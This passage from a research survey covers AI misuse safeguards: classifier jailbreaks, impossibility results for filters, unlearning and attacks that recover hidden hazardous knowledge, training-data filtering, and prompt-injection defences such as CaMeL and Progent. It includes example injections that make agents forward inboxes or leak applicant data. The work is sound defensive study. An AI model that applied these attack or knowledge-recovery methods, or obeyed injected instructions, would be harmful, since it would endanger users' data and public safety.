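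Both points are reasonable, but they change what the safety claim is about. If protection depends on banning people who set off many alarms, testing the filter alone can't establish the claim. The developer also needs evidence that it would notice repeated alarms and that attackers couldn't spread their attempts over many accounts. For this reason, the Institute recommends monitoring traffic across many interactions, and it doubts that better classifiers alone would be enough.

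Anthropic's researchers later tried the same attack on the company's latest deployed classifier, which reads the request and answer together. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack still evaded the classifier on 92–100% of attempts with 25 harmful biology prompts, depending on the model being guarded.

### What theory rules out

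Two sets of theorems suggest that some of these failures are unavoidable. Each depends on assumptions that real filters may not meet.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers input filters that run much faster than the model they guard and have no access to its weights. It proves that for some models, no such filter can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which a sender can make quickly but the recipient can open only with a set amount of computation. A model that can run long enough to open the puzzle can read a harmful instruction sealed inside, but a faster filter can't detect that the instruction is there.

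Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof behaves in a contrived way. They prove that there is a model no fast filter can protect, but it doesn't follow that Claude is such a model. Two further theorems cover slower filters, with no fixed limit on how much longer than the model they may run, but these theorems require the model to cooperate with the attacker through a secret or public key. Ball and colleagues note that contrived weaknesses sometimes become real ones. In 2016, for example, thieves stole more than $60 million by exploiting a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that had seemed a theoretical curiosity.

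Their theorem on output filters applies even if the filter has more computing power than the model, because the difficulty is in judging harm. The proof uses a standard of harmfulness that neither the model nor the filter can consult. A real case might be a complicated business plan whose consequences are hard to foresee. Ball and colleagues agree that an output filter is easy to build if harm is easy to recognise from an answer. Detailed instructions for making a weapon are closer to this easy case, provided the model hasn't disguised them.

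Ball and colleagues conclude that a filter outside the model can't guarantee safety. Anthropic's final system is partly inside the model, because it includes a probe that reads the model's activations. To act on a hidden instruction, the model would have to work out what the instruction says, and the result would have to be somewhere in those activations, where a probe could in principle find it. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the probe, but a probe trained on ordinary examples might still fail to recognise the decoded instruction.

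Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study defences that rewrite a prompt before the model sees it. They prove, with a machine-checked proof, that no such defence can have all three of these properties:

- It is continuous, so similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- It preserves utility, which means that it leaves safe prompts unchanged.
- It is complete, which means that every rewritten prompt has a harm score below the safety threshold.

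To see why, suppose that prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, that each number is its own harm score, and that a prompt is safe if it scores below 0.5. The defence must leave safe prompts such as 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. Because the defence is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, even though 0.5 isn't safe. In general, the theorem requires the space of prompts to be connected, with no gap between the safe and unsafe regions.

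On its own, this guarantees only a borderline failure, at a prompt whose score exactly equals the threshold. To show that clearly unsafe prompts also get through, Bhatt and colleagues need the extra condition that harm rises faster near the boundary than the defence can reduce it.

Constitutional Classifiers fall outside the theorem because they block exchanges without rewriting them. Bhatt and colleagues exclude classifiers that make a yes-or-no decision, output filters and systems that reject inputs. They also prove a version for finite sets of prompts, in which a complete defence must map some different prompts to the same result. This is hardly a problem for a filter, which is meant to give every harmful request the same refusal.

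The two papers identify conditions that a guarantee would have to avoid, such as a filter much weaker than its model or a standard of harm that nobody can check, but neither proves that a given deployed filter must fail. Ball and colleagues' result also gives developers a reason to be careful when cutting computing costs.

### Do jailbreaks ruin a model's abilities?

A failed filter matters less if the jailbreak also makes the model's answers worse, as complicated jailbreaks often do. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. They didn't find this reassuring, because the difference between the attacks suggested that attackers could develop methods that reduce accuracy less.

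Zhu and colleagues tested the idea more widely, with 28 jailbreaks, five Claude models and five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced attackers who had worked against deployed safeguards. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy when jailbroken, while Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning at maximum effort, lost 7.7%. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 did better on every set than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

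Nineteen of the jailbreaks disguise text with a cipher, and weaker models often fail to decode it. In an audit of three models, success at decoding correlated strongly with accuracy on the questions. Similarly, Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4 was vulnerable to an encoding that GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't read. If jailbreaks spoil answers mainly because models decode poorly, the protection this gives should disappear as models improve, and Zhu and colleagues found roughly this.

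The jailbreaks still caused some loss of performance on harder work. Across all models, accuracy fell by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which needs the most reasoning, compared with 12.0% on a test that mostly needs recall. In a preliminary experiment with a task for agents, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by 40%. Multiple-choice questions are also an imperfect measure of how well a model can guide someone through a long laboratory procedure.

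The average understates the problem, however, because an attacker can choose the best jailbreak. The UK Institute's attack lowered Opus 4.6's accuracy by 2%, and versions that evaded the classifier better did not degrade the answers more. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks reducing a model's ability in safety cases for the most capable models.

### False alarms and a paused release

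Anthropic added a classifier in 2026 after a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, then its top model, prompted US export controls. The classifier blocks the jailbreak technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. That figure covers only one known technique, so it gives little information about new ones. In August Anthropic loosened the model's biology filters, cutting blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms while still barring work such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

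In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic separately delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, as Nolan (2026) describes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

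Each failure of the same filter could do more harm with a more capable model, because the model can give more dangerous help and loses less of its ability when jailbroken. The pause therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the filters had got worse.

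## Unlearning dangerous knowledge

A jailbreak that gets past every filter does little harm if the model contains no dangerous knowledge. Unlearning methods try to remove specific knowledge from a trained model and leave the rest intact. Researchers first developed them for privacy and copyright. In safety work, they appeal most for open-weight models, because anyone can download these models and run them without the developer's filters.

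The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) says that an unlearned model should ideally be unable to show the unwanted behaviour even if someone tries to extract the knowledge, asks in a foreign language or fine-tunes the model a little. The report adds that existing methods often fall short.

### Erasing and hiding

A model may fail to answer a question because the answer is no longer in its weights, or because something in the model keeps the answer from coming out. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define the difference with an example. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine a world in which it dates from 1949, where a developer trains a model and applies unlearning in the same way. If unlearning erases the date, the final weights in the two worlds won't differ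 in any predictable way. In symbols,

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

θ is the trained weights, U is the unlearning process and Y is the correct answer. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If it is above zero, the weights still hold some information about the date, even if the model never gives it.

Researchers look for hidden knowledge in an unlearned model by trying to bring it back. They usually test for relearning, by fine-tuning the model briefly and checking whether the knowledge returns faster than the new training could have taught it. If the knowledge is only hidden, an attacker just has to disable whatever hides it, rather than find the knowledge elsewhere and supply it, as they would if it were gone.

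### What the main methods change

Ordinary training raises the probability a model assigns to a text. Gradient ascent lowers it for a "forget set" of texts about the unwanted topic. A text can always be made less probable, so the training keeps changing the weights, and the model can lose its other abilities too. A common variant, gradient difference, also trains the model normally on a "retain set" of harmless text.

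*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a more stable version of gradient ascent, called NPO, which adapts direct preference optimisation to use only rejected answers. Let r be the probability that the model now gives to a forget-set text, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. NPO minimises (2/β) log(1 + r^β), where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. Differentiating shows that NPO pushes the text's probability down 2r^β/(1 + r^β) times as hard as gradient ascent does. At the start r = 1, so the two methods push equally hard. With β = 1, once the text is a hundred times less probable than it was, NPO pushes about 2% as hard as gradient ascent.

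Both methods change what the model writes. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes its activations instead. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it together with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge without being dangerous themselves. RMU minimises

‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α‖h(s) − h₀(s)‖²

averaged over many tokens. Here t is a token from the forget set, s is a token from the retain set, and h gives the model's activations at a chosen layer. The vector u has length 1 and points in a random direction, which stays fixed throughout training, and c sets how far along it the target lies. The first term is therefore the squared distance between the activations on hazardous text and an arbitrary point. In the second term, h₀ gives the original model's activations, so the term grows if the model starts to process harmless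 text differently. The number α sets how much this counts.

Suppose that activations consist of two numbers, with u = (0.6, 0.8), c = 10 and α = 100. The target is then (6, 8). Moving a hazardous token's activations from (1, 2) to (5, 7) cuts the first term from 61 to 2. If the same change to the weights also moves a harmless token's activations by two units, the second term rises by 400, so training favours changes that affect only hazardous text. A model can satisfy this objective without losing the facts, by learning to recognise hazardous topics and scramble its activations when one comes up.

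RMU still did well on the tests. It cut the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open model, on the biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell by only one point. But as *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) points out, RMU's changes to the weights aren't interpretable, so inspecting them couldn't show whether the knowledge was gone.

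### How the first claims failed

Li and colleagues tested RMU against an optimised-suffix attack and against probes, and it withstood both. They also reported that fine-tuning on the whole forget set could undo the unlearning, but that set contains the hazardous material, so the model might have learned it again.

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) ruled this out by using only attacks that could teach the model little or nothing about the topic. They attacked three versions of Zephyr-7B: the published RMU version, one they had trained with NPO, and one they had trained by direct preference optimisation to refuse the same topics. The table gives accuracy on the 1,273 biology questions.

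| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading answers off intermediate layers | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Optimised text before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Deleting 0.9–2.4% of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Removing one direction per layer | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuning on ten harmless examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

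Fine-tuning on ten examples from the retain set restored 92% of the accuracy that RMU had removed. The examples contained none of the hazardous facts, so the facts must still have been in the weights. Removing a direction from the activations, as Arditi and colleagues did with refusal, restored the accuracy completely, so RMU had in effect given the model something like a refusal direction for biology.

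NPO resisted the attacks best, and Łucki and colleagues saw signs of deeper unlearning in it, but it had also lowered the model's MMLU score by six points. The optimised text restored multiple-choice accuracy, but the model's written answers were often wrong and overconfident, so the score overstates what an attacker would have gained.

Deeb and Roger designed a test that allows much more fine-tuning. They collected facts that are no help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then fine-tuned the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Since learning the training facts doesn't help the model guess the test facts, any test fact it recovers must still have been in the weights after unlearning. Each test used 157 questions and ran twice with different splits, which gives a margin of error of up to about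 5.5 points.

They applied gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers to Llama 3 8B. They then fine-tuned each unlearned model and the original in the same way, and divided the unlearned model's accuracy on the test facts by the original's. For facts learned in pretraining, this "recovery rate" was at least 88% for every method. The rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge the attack recovered, because guessing also earns points. If the original model scores 65%, guessing alone gives a recovery rate of 38%, and a rate of 88% means that the attack recovered about 80% of the accuracy above chance.

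The results were different when the researchers fine-tuned the model on made-up birthdays for people who don't exist and then applied unlearning. The recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods, though still high for RMU. Many unlearning benchmarks also fine-tune models on invented facts, so they may make unlearning look more robust than it is for knowledge from pretraining.

### Why low scores proved so little

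A model that has lost a fact and a model that hides it can give the same answers on a multiple-choice test. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed that even a perfect score would not prove the knowledge was gone. They trained a small model on English and Korean and another, the "oracle", on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's output probabilities on both languages until the two were almost identical. No test of outputs on such text could have told the models apart. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned Korean much faster.

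Chance is also the wrong baseline for WMDP. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. A model that had lost the hazardous facts but kept its general ability might well use such clues, so RMU's 29.9% looks more like a sign of disrupted processing than of ignorance.

Looking inside the model with the wrong tool could also mislead researchers. In the table above, reading answers off RMU's intermediate layers gave a score close to chance, although the knowledge was still in the weights. RMU's scrambled activations also interfered with the standard algorithm for optimising an attack, but the algorithm worked once Łucki and colleagues adapted it to RMU.

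### What hiding looks like inside a model

These results established that the methods mostly hide knowledge, and later studies examined how. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured each neuron's influence on an answer by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the answer's probability changes with that activation. Neurons with a positive score support the answer, and those with a negative score oppose it. Erasing a fact should weaken the supporting neurons, but in two models with three billion weights, unlearning facts about celebrities mostly strengthened the opposing ones.

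In one case, the model's poor performance showed that the knowledge was still hidden inside it. The researchers measured whether its middle and later layers favoured the right answer over a wrong one. After unlearning with gradient difference, they did so only about 20% of the time, while chance would give 50%. A model can't avoid the right answer that reliably unless it still has information about which answer is right.

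If opposing neurons are the problem, stopping them from growing should make unlearning last longer. Yang and colleagues added a penalty on their growth to gradient difference, then retrained the models on a tenth of the forgotten facts. In Llama 3.2, accuracy on the remaining facts rose from zero to 14.8% with the penalty and 48.1% without it. In Qwen 2.5, the figures were 4.8% and 27.8%. This is causal evidence for the opposing-neuron explanation, although the penalty may have had other effects.

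The figures are less precise than they look. The questions had three options, and the researchers retested only those the model had got wrong. A model that had lost the facts and guessed again would get about a third right, so scores below that level can't show which method erased more. NPO's 18.3% on Llama is also below that level. Several percentages match fractions with small denominators, such as 1/21 and 4/27, so there were probably few questions.

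Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation based on the geometry of activations. Activations vary a lot along a few "dominant" directions, which many texts share, and only slightly along the many others, which they call minor components. In Llama 3.1 8B, unlearning mostly changed the dominant directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes. Under simplifying assumptions, they derive the share of the change along direction k that relearning reverses:

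1 − exp(−c·σₖ²·T)

σₖ² is the variance of the activations along that direction, T is the number of training steps in the attack and c is a constant. Suppose that one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time relearning has reversed 99% of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 4.5% of the change along the second.

The obvious remedy is to make unlearning change the minor components. The researchers' method, MCU, does this by subtracting the dominant directions before computing the unlearning objective. They tested it with MLP Breaking, which disrupts the parts of the model thought to store facts, and with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the weight updates. The accuracies below are for WMDP's cybersecurity questions, where the original model scored 57.6%.

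| Method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| With MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| With CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| With both | 25.9% | 31.6% |

MCU does little alone, and CIR accounts for most of the improvement. The paper emphasises the gap between the scores before and after the attack, which MCU narrows from 17.0 to 5.7 points when added to CIR. But half of that narrowing comes from a higher score before the attack.

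Xiao and colleagues got better evidence by removing 32 random directions instead of the dominant ones. The score after relearning was 37.6%, about the same as with CIR alone, so it matters which directions the method avoids. However, on the biology questions, a version of MCU that removed the dominant directions but left in the average activation did worse than no MCU at all (35.4% compared with 29.7%), which fits the account poorly. The main experiments tested only relearning, and Xiao and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work.

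### Can geometry predict what will come back?

Running every known attack on every unlearned model takes a lot of computation, so a measurement that predicted the results would be useful. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) proposes one, which compares a model's activations on a question about, say, Harry Potter with its activations on the same question with the names changed. The differences should point in similar directions from one question to the next if the model contains knowledge of the subject, and scatter if it doesn't.

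The measure separated known from unknown subjects in all ten models tested, using 96 questions about Harry Potter and 100 about made-up authors. Predicting what attackers could recover after unlearning was harder. That analysis had 44 or 45 usable runs, from three models, three subjects and five unlearning methods. The best correlations with the success of three kinds of attack were around 0.5 in size, which leaves about three-quarters of the variation in rank unexplained. For a fourth kind, meant to detect whether a text was in the training data, no correlation remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

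The direction of the relationship also changed with the attack. More scatter correlated with less recovery when the attacker put examples in the prompt, but with more recovery when the attacker steered the activations or optimised a string of text. A developer therefore couldn't use scatter as a single measure of how safe a model is. Peleg and colleagues suggest a reason for the reversal but haven't tested it. They report correlations as strong as −0.89 at particular layers, but from only 11 to 15 runs.

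The largest omission from the four attacks is relearning, the attack that has done the most to discredit unlearning. The topics were Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare, so it is unclear whether the results apply to technical knowledge.

### Lasting methods or new scores?

Some earlier methods for making unlearning resist fine-tuning seemed to work until researchers tested them further. RepNoise, published in 2024, adds noise to a model's representations of harmful material to make fine-tuning less effective. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a RepNoise model with a wider range of training settings and recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. Lee and colleagues found that RepNoise and another method designed to resist relearning became much less effective when the relearning went on longer.

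Some newer methods still rely on tests that can't detect hidden knowledge. *DUET* (2026) trains a model to imitate a copy whose prompt tells it to avoid a topic. Telling the copy to ignore its instructions raised its score on 500 Harry Potter questions from 4.5 to 37.6, close to the original model's 40.0. The same attack raised the DUET model's score only from 6.0 to 7.3. DUET therefore resists this attack better than a prompt does, but a model with the knowledge still hidden in its weights would pass the same test.

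Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) tested their method more rigorously in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, using relearning and two of Łucki and colleagues' other attacks. They report that the method resisted these attacks better than earlier methods did. However, they were removing toxic language from models with at most about two billion weights, and toxic language may be easier to remove than factual knowledge.

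The accounts of hiding have therefore led to better methods. Those of Yang and colleagues and of Xiao and colleagues have some grade 3 support. But most of the evidence comes from the designers' own tests, and the formula for minor components implies that a longer attack recovers more. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) reviewed work up to mid-2026 in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* and concluded that none of the three families of methods they examined makes a model equivalent to one that never saw the data.

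### Leaving the data out

O'Brien and colleagues took the more direct approach of filtering dangerous material out of the data before training. They drew up a list of terms from hazardous biology papers and searched the training data for documents that contained at least two of them. Their stricter filter discarded all such documents, about 8% of the data for the first stage of training. A looser version passed some of them to a classifier, which kept those it judged harmless. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data and some on all of the data.

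The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on hazardous biology. They remained much worse on hazardous biology through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biology papers, whereas earlier defences had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid Circuit Breakers, the defence that reroutes harmful activations.

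The explanation is that a model can't reveal what it never learned. The experiment tests this directly, because the models differ in their training data and little else. If this is right, the protection should stop when somebody supplies the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues checked this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one.

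Adding Circuit Breakers made the models bad at using the abstracts, so the two defences partly compensate for each other's weaknesses. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who already has the text gains less from the model, since they could read the text themselves. This is less reassuring if the model is an agent that can find and combine many sources for a novice.

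Filtering also can't help with models that already exist, and a filter will miss some documents. The longest fine-tuning attack tested took about 17 hours on two processors, so a better-funded attacker might still succeed. A more capable model might also work out some of the missing facts from the legitimate biology left in its training data.

### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

Lee and colleagues looked for a way to get a similar result with less compute. In distillation, which developers already use to make smaller, cheaper models, a "student" model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a "teacher". If the teacher is an unlearned model and the student starts with random weights, the student can learn only what the teacher's outputs reveal, not knowledge that remains hidden in the teacher's weights.

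Their experiment with the English-only oracle supports this explanation. A student with random starting weights also learned to match the oracle's outputs, but unlike the bilingual model, it was about as slow to learn Korean as the oracle. The two models had the same outputs and differed only in their starting weights, so the hidden knowledge must have been in the bilingual model's starting weights. Students of teachers that had undergone ordinary unlearning also relearned much more slowly than their teachers, some almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

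Training a student from scratch takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model by moving its weights partway towards random values, then repairing it by distillation. More damage gave more protection but took more computation to repair. At its strongest, this method matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the computation and needing labels for only 0.01% of the data.

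Those results come from models with about 100 million weights. On WMDP, with a model of two billion weights, the method slowed relearning but lowered the model's MMLU score by nearly five points, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they did too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original training. The student can also learn any unwanted knowledge that the teacher still reveals in its answers, and in the arithmetic experiments the teacher with the poorest unlearning produced a less robust student.

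Lee and colleagues tested relearning but not whether the student can use knowledge supplied in the prompt. Their explanation gives no reason to expect protection in that case, because distillation is meant to preserve the student's general ability to read a passage and reason about it. A student that never learned a fact could still use it if the prompt contained it.

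## Defences whose reason for working is known

It is easy to explain why leaving dangerous material out of the training data works. A few other defences are equally easy to explain, because they don't depend on how the model reacts to an attack.

Databases once had a problem much like prompt injection. In an SQL injection, a visitor types database commands into a web form, and the site's software pastes them into a query and runs them. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that programmers solved this by fixing the structure of each query before inserting the visitor's text, rather than by getting better at recognising malicious input. The database could then no longer read that text as a command. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, so CaMeL separates them outside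 the model.

### CaMeL and an email

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) uses the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in their last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. An attacker who wrote that email could hide an instruction in it to forward the user's whole inbox to a stranger.

1. The planning model reads the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program with three steps: fetch the last email, extract Bob's address from it, and send the reminder to that address.
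2. The interpreter fetches the email and attaches tags that record where it came from and who may read it.
3. A second, quarantined model reads the email. It has no tools, and its answer must have the form of an email address. The hidden instruction may fool it, but the program has no step that forwards the inbox, and this model can't add one.
4. The interpreter stores the address with the email's tags, because the address came from the email. The planning model never sees it.
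5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks its policy, which allows a message only to a recipient the user trusts. For any other address, it asks the user to approve the message.

The last two steps are needed because the hidden text could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The reminder would then go to the wrong person without any change to the plan. Willison's earlier design had the two models but no tags, and CaMeL's designers showed that it was open to this attack.

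### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls the first part of the guarantee control-flow integrity. The user's request and other trusted information, such as descriptions of the tools, determine a program, and the agent can make only the tool calls in that program. Untrusted data can still affect which branch of the program runs. For example, when a user asks the agent to cancel a booking if the restaurant emails that it is closed, whoever writes that email can cause the cancellation.

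The second part of the protection comes from the policies, which restrict the data that each call may use. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) worked out how much each part contributes on AgentDojo's banking tasks. In 97 of 144 pairings of a task with an attack, the attack needs a tool call or file read that the plan for the user's task would not contain, so fixing the plan is generally enough to stop it. In the other 47, the plan may already include the call that the attacker wants, such as a payment, so the policies have to provide the protection.

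A plan can also be so permissive that fixing it in advance does not protect the user. One banking task is to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In a rerun of CaMeL without policy checks, the planning model wrote a loop that could call any of the tools, depending on the file's contents. Attacks succeeded in two trials without violating control-flow integrity, since every call was in the plan.

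### Where the assumptions can fail

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, which is a mistake if the user has pasted in a stranger's text. Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. If the policies ask for approval too often, users may start approving everything, a risk that CaMeL's designers acknowledge. *CaMeLoT* points out that each check concerns a single tool call, so the policies can't naturally express a rule about a whole task, such as that an agent must resolve or escalate a security incident before it finishes.

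Garby and colleagues also found a case in which the interpreter tracks data incorrectly. Suppose a variable starts as "yes" and the program changes it to "no" only if a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is low, CaMeL marks the variable as secret when it makes the change. If the balance is high, the variable stays public, but its unchanged value reveals that the balance is high. This flaw weakens the policy checks but doesn't let an attacker add steps to the plan.

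CaMeL has no proof that its tracking is sound, so its support falls short of grade 5. Its designers had already demonstrated other leaks.

Garby and colleagues built an alternative whose data tracking comes with machine-checked proofs. Their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on the banking tasks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill using the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent can do such tasks only by "endorsing" the file, or marking its contents as trustworthy. When the researchers disabled endorsement, this attack failed, but the agent could no longer do some legitimate tasks.

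CaMeL also does not cover harms that consist only of text. A poisoned document can still lead to a misleading summary, which the user may act on.

### The cost in usefulness

Narisetty and colleagues, citing CaMeL's original paper, report that an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. Later tests found larger drops in task completion. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports that CaMeL with no policies switched on lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. In Garby and colleagues' rerun, policy checks blocked every attack but roughly halved task completion, to 18 of 48 runs.

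The restriction that protects CaMeL's agent also causes most of its disadvantage in the maintenance tests. An ordinary agent that finds something unexpected in a document can take an extra step, but CaMeL's agent can't unless the program already allows for it. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes another group of researchers who openly accept this trade-off and whose designs deliberately prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks".

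### A failure that the explanation made repairable

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, in which a coordinator asks one agent to query a database and another to send messages. The user wanted a summary of job applicants sent to a colleague, and the researchers planted an instruction in the database. The first two agents correctly treated the instruction as untrusted data. But the coordinator's program pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, whose planning model treats any request as coming from a trusted user. The messaging agent then emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

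The researchers also proved that any system with more than one agent and an untrusted source of data can violate control-flow integrity if its agents can pass on what their tools return. Their fix splits each message between agents into a trusted instruction and a sealed packet of data, and the interpreter blocks tool output from entering the instruction. In tests on five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and zero with the fix. All the attacks that got past the separate CaMeLs had used tool output passed from one agent to another.

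When attackers broke Circuit Breakers, nobody could tell which part of its rationale had failed. In this case, the researchers could identify the false assumption, that an agent's instructions always come from someone trustworthy, and design a repair that made it true again. The test used a fixed set of attacks, so its result of zero successful attacks is weaker evidence than the reasoning behind the repair.

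### Progent under an adaptive attack

Progent enforces permissions outside the model. Developers can add it to an existing agent without rebuilding the agent. A language model writes rules for the user's task and can loosen them as the work proceeds. Ordinary software then checks the name and arguments of every tool call against those rules. The check is easy to explain, but whether the rules are right depends on a model's judgement.

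In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues aimed an adaptive attack at that judgement. They injected text that presented the harmful action as a routine step someone had already authorised, hoping the model would widen the rules to allow it. They ran each condition three times with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B.

| Measure | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
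| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack messaging | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, probably because it was a poor attack. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the mild wording meant to reassure the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey. They stress that they tried one hand-written template on a weak model, with eight user tasks in each setting. They didn't try an optimised attack, or one that uses only tools the rules already allow. They also work for a company that builds security products on the same principle. The office tasks don't test Progent, because the attacks failed there even without it. Excluding those tasks, the three averages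 are about 39%, 6% and 4%.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran a stronger test, in which a language model revised each injection over six rounds after seeing which versions had worked. Against an agent using GPT-4o-mini, these attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence and 7.7% with Progent. A filter called PIGuard had stopped every static attack on the same agent, but the revised attacks got past it 28.0% of the time.

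The explanation for Progent predicts this difference. A filter looks for text that resembles an instruction, so an attacker can evade it by disguising the instruction as ordinary data. Progent checks what the agent tries to do, so rewording the injection doesn't make a forbidden call permissible. DRIFT also restricts an agent's actions, but it uses a language model to look for conflicting instructions. It was more sensitive to rewording, which raised the attack success rate from 2.6% to 6.4%.

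The contrast was greatest when the user left the choice of action to a document, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. The revised attacks succeeded on about half of such tasks against three filters, but on at most 11% against Progent. According to Ma and colleagues, on these tasks Progent often permits only tools that read data. That blocks the attacker, but it would also stop the agent from sending a payment that really was on the user's list.

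### Certificates from random noise

A mathematical proof can also explain why a defence works. One such proof concerns image classifiers and the subtle alterations that fool them.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, put the classifier inside a vote. They add random noise to many copies of an image, classify each copy and return the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer, and q the probability that it gets the runner-up. They prove that an alteration can't change the winner if its size is less than

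R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.99 becomes about 2.33. If σ = 0.5, p = 0.99 and q = 0.01, then R ≈ 0.25 × 4.65 ≈ 1.16. An alteration of size 1 can change one pixel by 255 levels of brightness, or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each.

The proof relies on the overlap between noisy copies of the original image and noisy copies of the altered one. If the alteration is small relative to the noise, the two sets nearly coincide, so a classifier that gives the same answer for almost all of the first set can't give a different answer for most of the second. Even for the classifier whose answers would change the most, the majority vote stays the same for any alteration smaller than R.

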